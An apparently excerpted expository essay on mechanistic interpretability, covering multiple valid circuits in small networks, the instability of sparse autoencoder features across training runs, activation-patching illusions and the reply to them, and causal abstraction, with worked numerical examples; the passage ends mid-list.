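| A, B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | From neurons 1 and 2 | From neurons 3 and 4 | Output |
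|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 give the right answers without the other neurons, and so do neurons 3 and 4, so each pair is a perfect circuit. The first pair uses the method "A or B, but not both", and the second uses "A without B, or B without A". The intact network uses both methods and adds the results, so an explanation that mentions only one pair leaves out half of what produces the output.

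Some of the 85 circuits may therefore count as competing explanations only because a circuit passes the test if it could do the job alone. Mechanists have a stricter requirement, that an explanation include all the parts that contribute in the intact system. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, that an explanation should account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out.

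This would not obviously help with the many interpretations of a single circuit. Neuron 1 has the activations 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it looks like an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as a 1, and like an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. The rest of the circuit can sometimes determine which label is right, but if other neurons carry the same information, both may fit. The problem may be that we are giving a two-valued label to a neuron that has three values. "It counts the inputs that are 1" would be a better description than either gate, but the search allowed only gates.

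The number of explanations also depended on the size of the network and the number of tasks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matched algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network in the size experiment had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers of circuits and algorithms both fell when the network had to compute several logic functions at once, up to four. We would expect this if a richer phenomenon puts more constraints on the parts.

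Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that isn't can still be useful for prediction and control. Such an explanation may be enough for some purposes, but someone who wants to know whether a network will still work after losing neurons 1 and 2 also needs to know about neurons 3 and 4.

### Comparing algorithms without stating them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from this result and take on the easier task of finding out whether two networks have the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm itself. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

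Nobody can list every network that uses a given algorithm, so researchers use a sample to test whether two networks use the same one. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which produces variants that should still use the same algorithm as the original. They then check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as close if a weighted sum of one can reproduce the other. Each network should nearly always be closer to its own variant if the two networks use different algorithms, but only about half the time if they use the same one.

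The final score is 1 for an even split and 0 if a network's own variant always wins. For example, if a network's own variant wins 11 of 20 comparisons over ten rounds of two comparisons each, it averages 1.1 wins per round. This is 0.1 away from an even split, so the score is 0.9.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting algorithm paired with a counting one scored 0.01. The method can therefore detect partial similarity, which a yes-or-no test of whether Clocks and Pizzas are the same would miss.

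Sun and Toneva also applied it to trained language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits to identify who received something in a sentence. The average similarity score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

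The method doesn't require researchers to state an algorithm, but it still requires a decomposition. To make variants of a trained model, a researcher must already know which parts lie outside the circuit, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier studies. If a network has 85 perfect circuits, the parts that are safe to change depend on which circuit the researcher chose. Anyone who used the method to settle the argument about Clocks and Pizzas would face the same problem.

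### From small systems to large ones

The XOR network is a counterexample to the claim that the criteria Méloux and colleagues tested guarantee a unique explanation, and no result from a larger model could change that. But it doesn't show how many explanations a large model has. In the experiments, the number of explanations increased with the number of neurons and decreased with the number of tasks. Large language models have far more neurons and perform far more tasks than these networks, and we can't tell from the small networks which effect would be stronger.

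Méloux and colleagues also looked at a somewhat larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

Successes are harder to generalise. Nanda and colleagues point out that their network solved one task with one circuit, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Existing mathematics also helped them, since it was natural to describe modular addition in terms of angles on a circle long before anyone trained a network to do it. Nobody has a comparable theory of refusing harmful requests that would suggest which units to look for.

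The behavior to be explained in the small networks was also beyond dispute. Four rows of a truth table define XOR, and 12,769 sums define addition modulo 113, so if an explanation failed, the researcher could be sure that the explanation was at fault. When an explanation of refusal in a language model fails, the researcher may have the wrong units, but refusal may also be a poor choice of behavior to explain, as Donkey Kong was for the microprocessor.

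## Repeated decompositions of the same network

Nobody has a list of the true parts of a large language model, so researchers can't check a proposed decomposition against one. But they can run the same method again and compare the results. If two runs give different units, they can't both have found the network's one complete set of parts. Researchers have mostly run this test on sparse autoencoders, whose results depend on several of the experimenter's choices.

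### How a sparse autoencoder proposes units

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

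x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one position in a text. The encoder multiplies them by its weights W_enc, adds constants b_enc, and applies σ, which sets negative totals to zero. The result, f(x), lists the activation of each dictionary feature. The columns of W_dec are the directions that make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then adds the results and another set of constants to get the reconstruction x̂.

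Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S is often the sum of the feature activations and λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. A popular alternative, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input.

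The experimenter chooses the number of features, the value of λ or k, and the text. A random seed determines the starting weights for training. None of these comes from the network under study.

A small example shows how the first two choices affect the result. Suppose a layer produces two numbers and responds to base64, a way of writing computer files as text. Letters in base64 text give (4, 3), digits give (4, −3), and the two are equally common. The table shows the loss on a letter for three possible dictionaries, with λ = 1. The loss on a digit is the same.

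| Directions in the dictionary | How they rebuild (4, 3) | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 × (1, 0) | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 5 × (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) | 0 | 7 | 7 |

With room for one feature, the best direction is (1, 0), and the feature responds to all base64 text. With room for two, that feature splits into one for letters and one for digits. The encoder can tell letters from digits by multiplying the layer's two numbers by 5/8 and 5/6 and adding the results, which gives 5 for a letter and 0 for a digit.

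A dictionary with three entries could keep the general feature and add two more for what distinguishes letters from digits. This would describe the layer just as accurately, but its loss would be higher than the split dictionary's because it needs two active features per input. The penalty therefore removes the general feature, whether or not the rest of the network uses the difference between letters and digits.

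### Splitting and absorption

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found this kind of splitting in a one-layer language model. They increased the dictionary size in steps from 512 features, the number of neurons in the layer, to over 131,000. A base64 feature in a small dictionary split into three features for letters, digits and encoded plain text in a larger dictionary.

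*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting with an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. The researchers tried to predict the letter from the single most useful feature, then from the best two, and so on. A jump in accuracy when they added a feature meant that the letter's feature had split. In one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model, accuracy jumped for L when they added a second feature but hardly changed for N.

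Sparse autoencoders can also have a less obvious fault, called absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the example of an autoencoder with a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". If the direction for "lion" already includes the part for starting with L, the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by leaving the general one off. The general feature then responds to words that start with L, except "lion". Someone who took this feature for a part of the network might look for a reason why the network treats "lion" differently, when the exception comes from the autoencoder. *A is for Absorption* reports more absorption in autoencoders that were wider or had fewer active features.

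Leask and colleagues studied eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They tested whether any dictionary size gave canonical units, which they defined as a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. The 1,536-feature dictionary contained 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

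Researchers tested whether features could be broken down by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein split into entries for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. When a language model was given descriptions of the entries, it picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

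The first of these tests is more damaging than the second. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so much of "Einstein" was left unexplained. The researchers also chose its size, and a third autoencoder might break down "famous people". In any case, a part can have parts of its own, as the heart's ventricles do.

### Do features persist in larger dictionaries?

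Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a correct list of features. They prove that if a network's activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and enough different combinations occur, no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features, and any smaller list must sometimes use at least twice as many. They compare using a different list to inventing a word for "sidewalk-tree", which saves words until someone needs to describe a tree in a field.

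Peng and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the list exists, but it has consequences that they could test. A dictionary that is too small should contain the most common true features, and these should persist as it grows. General features that vanish through splitting should return once the dictionary has room for every true feature. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that convert texts into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. For words that start with "a", recovery of the general feature got worse as the dictionary grew and then improved. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that splitting comes mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

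They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. The directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in the base64 example have a similarity of 0.8, so a general feature could count as persisting when only one of its halves did. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, which is little evidence about the other 128,000 in the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues found stronger evidence by checking the dictionaries against known categories of word beginnings, places and species. The two largest dictionaries recovered these categories best at every level of generality.

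### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both autoencoders were trained on the same text in the same order, and only the random seed differed. An autoencoder's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs features one-to-one across the two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

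By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their features. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. More features found a match as runs were added, but the gain was slow, and with nine seeds about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of the unshared features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions of its activity based on its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A researcher who had trained only one of these autoencoders would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

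### Readable features in a random network

A clear description of a feature is weak evidence that the feature is a unit, because sparse autoencoders also find describable features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. They trained autoencoders on the randomized models and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model then used each description to judge which marked words had actually activated the feature.

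In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh random numbers each time a word occurred, so the word no longer had a consistent form, and scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that much of the structure in the features comes from the text. Each word always enters a random network as the same numbers, and random weights scramble those numbers without erasing the differences between words.

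However, features in later layers of the trained networks tended to respond to a wider variety of words, while those in random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average description score cannot reveal whether autoencoders find anything extra in a trained network. Like the waves in the networks that could not add, the features of a random network are units but not components of any ability to use language.

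Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and randomised the autoencoder. In one version they fixed every direction in the dictionary at its random starting value, and in another they let each direction move at most about 37 degrees from it. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on the usual tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting known concepts from individual features. If nearly random directions can score this well, a high score is not evidence that training found the right directions.

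### Stable features and shared regions

Measuring how often a feature reappears takes more than two seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature in one of them reappeared in the others. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of runs. Agreement was much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different network and dictionaries half the size, and they required only the decoder directions to match.

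Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling. A typical description of an unstable feature was "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". A stable feature might instead respond to phrases that express a purpose, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones.

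The unstable features had different directions in different runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace of the layer's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues summarised the unstable features from one run with a limited number of main directions, and these accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for those of the original run.

A plane shows how this can happen. Any point in the plane can be rebuilt by adding positive amounts of three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, or of three directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every direction in one set is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, which is a cosine similarity of at most 0.5. The two sets therefore have no matches, even though they describe the same plane and nothing about the plane favours either set.

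Some real cases may be like this. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which a cluster of features for the names of weekdays formed a circle. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so the natural unit there could be a plane, like the ones in the networks that do modular addition. But the region that Gerasimov and colleagues found is far bigger than a plane. By their measure, it takes up around 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features. If it consists of many small units, the evidence does not show how to divide it into them.

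### Making the runs agree

Researchers can raise agreement between seeds considerably by changing how they train the autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. JumpReLU is a design in which each feature has its own learned threshold. Variation explained is the share of variation in the layer's activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

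| Design | Active features per input | Variation explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older design with a sparsity penalty has almost no unstable features, but it reproduces the activations less accurately. TopK becomes more stable when fewer features are active, but it also loses some accuracy.

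Training on more text also makes features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 with a reference that they had trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, one design reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2 per cent of its features. With 50 million, it shared 29 per cent. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off would stop much too early to get reproducible features. The improvement seems to have a limit, since the proportion of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens.

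Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to the loss. On a small Pythia model, the share of features that matched across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, this share counts only features still working after training, and the penalty eliminated most features, reducing one autoencoder from 16,384 working features to 1,699. The number of shared features perhaps doubled, from at most 330 to around 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that much of the benefit comes from arriving at a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones.

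Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. This is a practical way to get a dependable dictionary, but once researchers select features for agreement, the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the features are real.

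### Disagreement when there are real units

An autoencoder can miss units that exist, so the seed studies don't show that a network has no real units. Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs explained about two thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions (3 out of 3,200 in one case). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent, so the other designs failed on data from which the directions could be recovered. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, even TopK recovered only 43 per cent, and the other designs found 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all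 of these were the most common ones.

Ghosh and colleagues list conditions under which two runs should end with the same features. The runs must have the same goal and enough data, training must get close to the lowest possible loss, and only one set of features can achieve that loss. When runs with the same goal disagree, any of the other three conditions may have failed. If there was too little data or training ended far from the lowest loss, the disagreement has no bearing on whether the network has units. Even a tie between several sets of features for the lowest loss is a fact about the loss, which the researchers chose.

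The alternative conclusion, that the real unit is a plane or some larger region, has more support, but it doesn't follow either. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial system with 100 known directions, of which 80 were spread throughout a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on the region they occupied. This closely resembles the pattern in GPT-2. But the true units in the artificial system were single directions by design, and the 20 in the plane were too crowded for the autoencoders to separate. Gerasimov and colleagues later recovered some of them by examining what was left of an activation after subtracting the stable features.

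If repeated decompositions find the same region but different directions within it, the region could be the unit, or it could hold many units that the method can't tell apart. To decide between these, we would need to know how the network uses the region. If later layers treat all directions within a plane alike, or use a position on a circle as the addition networks do, the plane is the better candidate. If they respond to a few particular directions in the plane, those directions are better candidates.

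### Agreement on units the network may not use

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent runs, given unlimited data, would produce approximately the same dictionary. Identifiability is useful, but it is a property of the method. In the base64 example, every run with room for two features could learn the same pair, one for letters and one for digits, because that pair has the lowest loss. The next layer might use only the first of the two numbers and so treat letters and digits alike. The runs would then consistently find a distinction that the network never uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly say that identifiability concerns what researchers can reliably recover, not what entities exist.

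Autoencoders can also agree because they started from the same initial values. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that used a published collection of autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned from the developers that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions can stay close to their starting values and still score well, so some of the matches may be between directions that started with the same values.

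Designs also seem to rank differently on consistency than on accuracy. JumpReLU was more consistent than TopK on GPT-2, but on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data it recovered almost none of the equally common directions, while TopK recovered nearly all of them. The two studies used very different data, so this is only weak evidence, but it is a reason not to choose a design for its consistency alone.

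Agreement between runs is more informative when the runs differ in more than their random seeds. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, has no random seed, so it gives the same answer every time on the same data. When Peng and colleagues ran it on different collections of text, no two sets of results shared more than 15 per cent of their directions. Sparse autoencoders shared between 26 and 59 per cent, so what they found depended less on the particular texts.

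The best evidence that stable features reflect something about the network is another comparison with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed study on an untrained GPT-2. Many of the features still had good descriptions, but hardly any were stable. If the runs agreed only because of the autoencoder or regularities in the text, they should have agreed here too. So training gives the network some structure that makes the runs agree.

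This still leaves open whether the network uses that structure in the pieces into which the autoencoder divides it. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on what remained. Removing stable features made its next-word predictions much worse. Removing unstable features did little harm, although they removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. The stable features together evidently carry information that later layers depend on. But a dictionary that divided the same information along other directions would also carry it, so removing enough of its features should do similar damage.

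## Interventions on candidate parts

Removing many features at once can't show whether each one is a real part of the network. A more direct test is to change only one unit and see what happens. Biologists do this with cells and proteins, and Craver gave the best-known account of how such experiments can show that something is a component.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises the two conditions that Craver set out in a 2007 book. A component must be part of the whole, and the two must be mutually manipulable, meaning that an ideal intervention on either would change what the other does.

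Damaging the heart's muscle cells weakens its pumping. Making the heart pump harder, for example by asking the person to run upstairs, makes the muscle cells contract harder. The heart's thumping sound also gets louder when the heart pumps harder, but muffling the sound has no effect on the pumping, so the sound is a by-product.

An ideal intervention on one thing affects another only through the first. In 2017 the philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini argued that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way, because its parts are not separate from it. When running upstairs makes the heart pump harder, the harder contractions of its cells are part of the harder pumping, not an effect of it, so anyone who changes the pumping has already changed the cells. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, defends Craver's account against several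 critics. She describes their general complaint as being that the account is inconsistent, because it uses a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed not to be causal.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) responded by revising the account in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*. They now treat relevance to a mechanism as "causal betweenness", an idea close to one Harinen (2014) proposed in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we describe the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and the components are the causal intermediates. In the heart example, the input might be a nerve signal and the output blood flow. An experimenter can change the signal and look for a change in the muscle cells, then change the cells and look for a change in the flow. Neither experiment requires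 intervening on the whole.

Baumgartner and Casini argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the new account does not keep the spirit of the old one, which was meant to describe a non-causal relation and to separate components from everything else. The first aim seems to be lost, but that matters little for neural networks. A network computes in a definite order from input to output, so the meaning of "between" is clear. Separating components from everything else is harder, because every neuron lies between the input and the output.

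### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers can test both halves of the revised account on a network much more easily than on a heart.

| What the unit must do | How to test it in a network |
|---|---|
| Respond to the input | Run the network on two inputs and compare the unit's activations |
| Affect the output | Remove the unit's contribution (ablation), or add a chosen amount to it (steering) |
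| Both | Give the unit the activation it has on another input (patching) |

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores the activation of one unit, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the unit's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the unit seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are. The patch can work only if the unit's activation differs between the two sentences and the difference can affect the answer.

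Steering is weaker evidence about normal operation, since a researcher can push a unit to a value that no input would produce. Ablation can miss a unit that contributes to a behaviour, because other parts of a language model can compensate for its removal.

Biologists usually have a particular protein or cell in mind before they intervene on it, but researchers studying a neural network can let a computer search for the unit. Distributed alignment search starts with an arbitrary direction in a layer and adjusts it until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The direction it finds is bound to do well on the test used to choose it, whether or not the network normally uses that direction.

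### A patch through an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues built a small network to show how this can go wrong. It has three neurons, and its output always equals its input. The first and third neurons copy the input, while the second is always zero. The output is zero times the first neuron, plus twice the second, plus the third, so the input reaches the output only through the third neuron. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it only if its value were not zero.

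| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with neuron 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction combining neurons 1 and 2 patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patched direction gives equal weight to neurons 1 and 2. Their total is 1 on the first input and 5 on the second, so the patch adds 2 to each neuron to raise the total by 4. The change to neuron 1 has no effect on the output, but the change to neuron 2 raises the output by 4. The combined direction responds to the input because of neuron 1 and affects the output because of neuron 2, but it carries nothing from input to output in normal operation.

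Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, John then hands some milk to someone, and the model has to name the recipient. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that some attention heads signal which name to avoid, and that later heads use the signal to copy the other name. They had found no significant contribution from the one layer of neurons between the two groups of heads.

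The search still found a direction in that layer that seemed to carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues compared it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patched unit | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
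|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer of neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that the next set of weights cancels out. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues defined it by the weights of the three heads that do most of the copying. Removing this part hardly changed the effect of patching the direction in the residual stream, but it eliminated most of the effect in the layer of neurons. Patching that whole layer made the model slightly more confident of the right answer. If a direction carried the signal in normal operation, patching it should not have a large effect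 when patching the whole layer has no such effect.

The layer has room for many such directions. It has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts about places in a larger version of GPT-2. This may explain why other researchers had found that a method that edits facts by changing a model's weights worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction, so it too could work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

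### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a direction that the network uses will often have a disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, they remove the disconnected part of the direction for neuron 3, which everyone agrees carries the number, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along what is left, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is only 1.8, so neuron 3 would also count as an illusion by this test.

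That result depends on whether the remainder of the direction is rescaled before patching. Its length is about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale such remainders to a length of 1. Rescaling makes the output exactly 5, which removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues think it would make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated this way, so the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, which supports the broader complaint.

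Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that if we describe the three neurons in their example by a rotated set of directions, the misleading direction can take over the role of neuron 3. The direction is therefore misleading only if we have already accepted the original neurons as the units. They argue that this does not justify treating the direction in GPT-2 as a unit, because a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components of the model, such as the layer of neurons and the residual stream.

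Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, whereas they routinely saw much higher rates in other work, around 85 per cent in one study. They point out that a patch could halve a model's preference without changing its behaviour, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. But GPT-2's average preference for the right name was about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7 per cent would bring that down to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in a layer that otherwise seems to do nothing.

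Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" may do nothing more general than produce the answer "Rome".

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got much the same results for the residual stream and the layer of neurons. They also searched the individual attention heads in the layer that adds most of the signal, and found no direction in any single head that could switch any answers. Searching the two most important heads together switched less than 20 per cent of answers, and the rate rose as they added more heads. Patching one head at a time would have missed this signal because the heads carry it together.

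### Matching an algorithm to a network

Patching tests one unit at a time, but researchers often want to know whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction formalizes this question. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if an alignment map links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. The alignment specifies where the network represents each variable by assigning each one its own block of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions is not enough by itself to locate the variables.

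One algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the tens digits, adds the ones digits, and records whether there is a 1 to carry. For 27 + 64, the tens digits add up to 8 and there is a 1 to carry, so the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, there is nothing to carry. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but use the carry from 18 + 11, it gives 81. A network that follows this algorithm should also give 81 when we make the same swap in its activations.

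Now imagine a network in which two neurons together hold the sum of the tens digits, t, and the carry, c. Neuron 1 has the activation t + 3c and neuron 2 has t − c. The network uses their average, t + c, as the tens digit of its answer, and gets the ones digit from elsewhere.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| 18 + 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 27 + 64, with neuron 1 from 18 + 11 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
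| 27 + 64, with neuron 2 from 18 + 11 | 11 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 27 + 64, with the carry from 18 + 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Swapping either neuron gives nonsense. The carry, c, is a quarter of the difference between the neurons, and t is (neuron 1 + 3 × neuron 2) / 4. To swap only the carry, we convert the activations to t and c, change c from 1 to 0, and convert back. The tens digit becomes 8, as it should under the algorithm.

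This alignment map is linear because it uses only weighted sums. Researchers usually choose linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. A map can be as complicated as researchers like, as long as it is reversible so that they can translate the altered variables back into activations.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that performs the same task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

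- The possible inputs can be listed, as all sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

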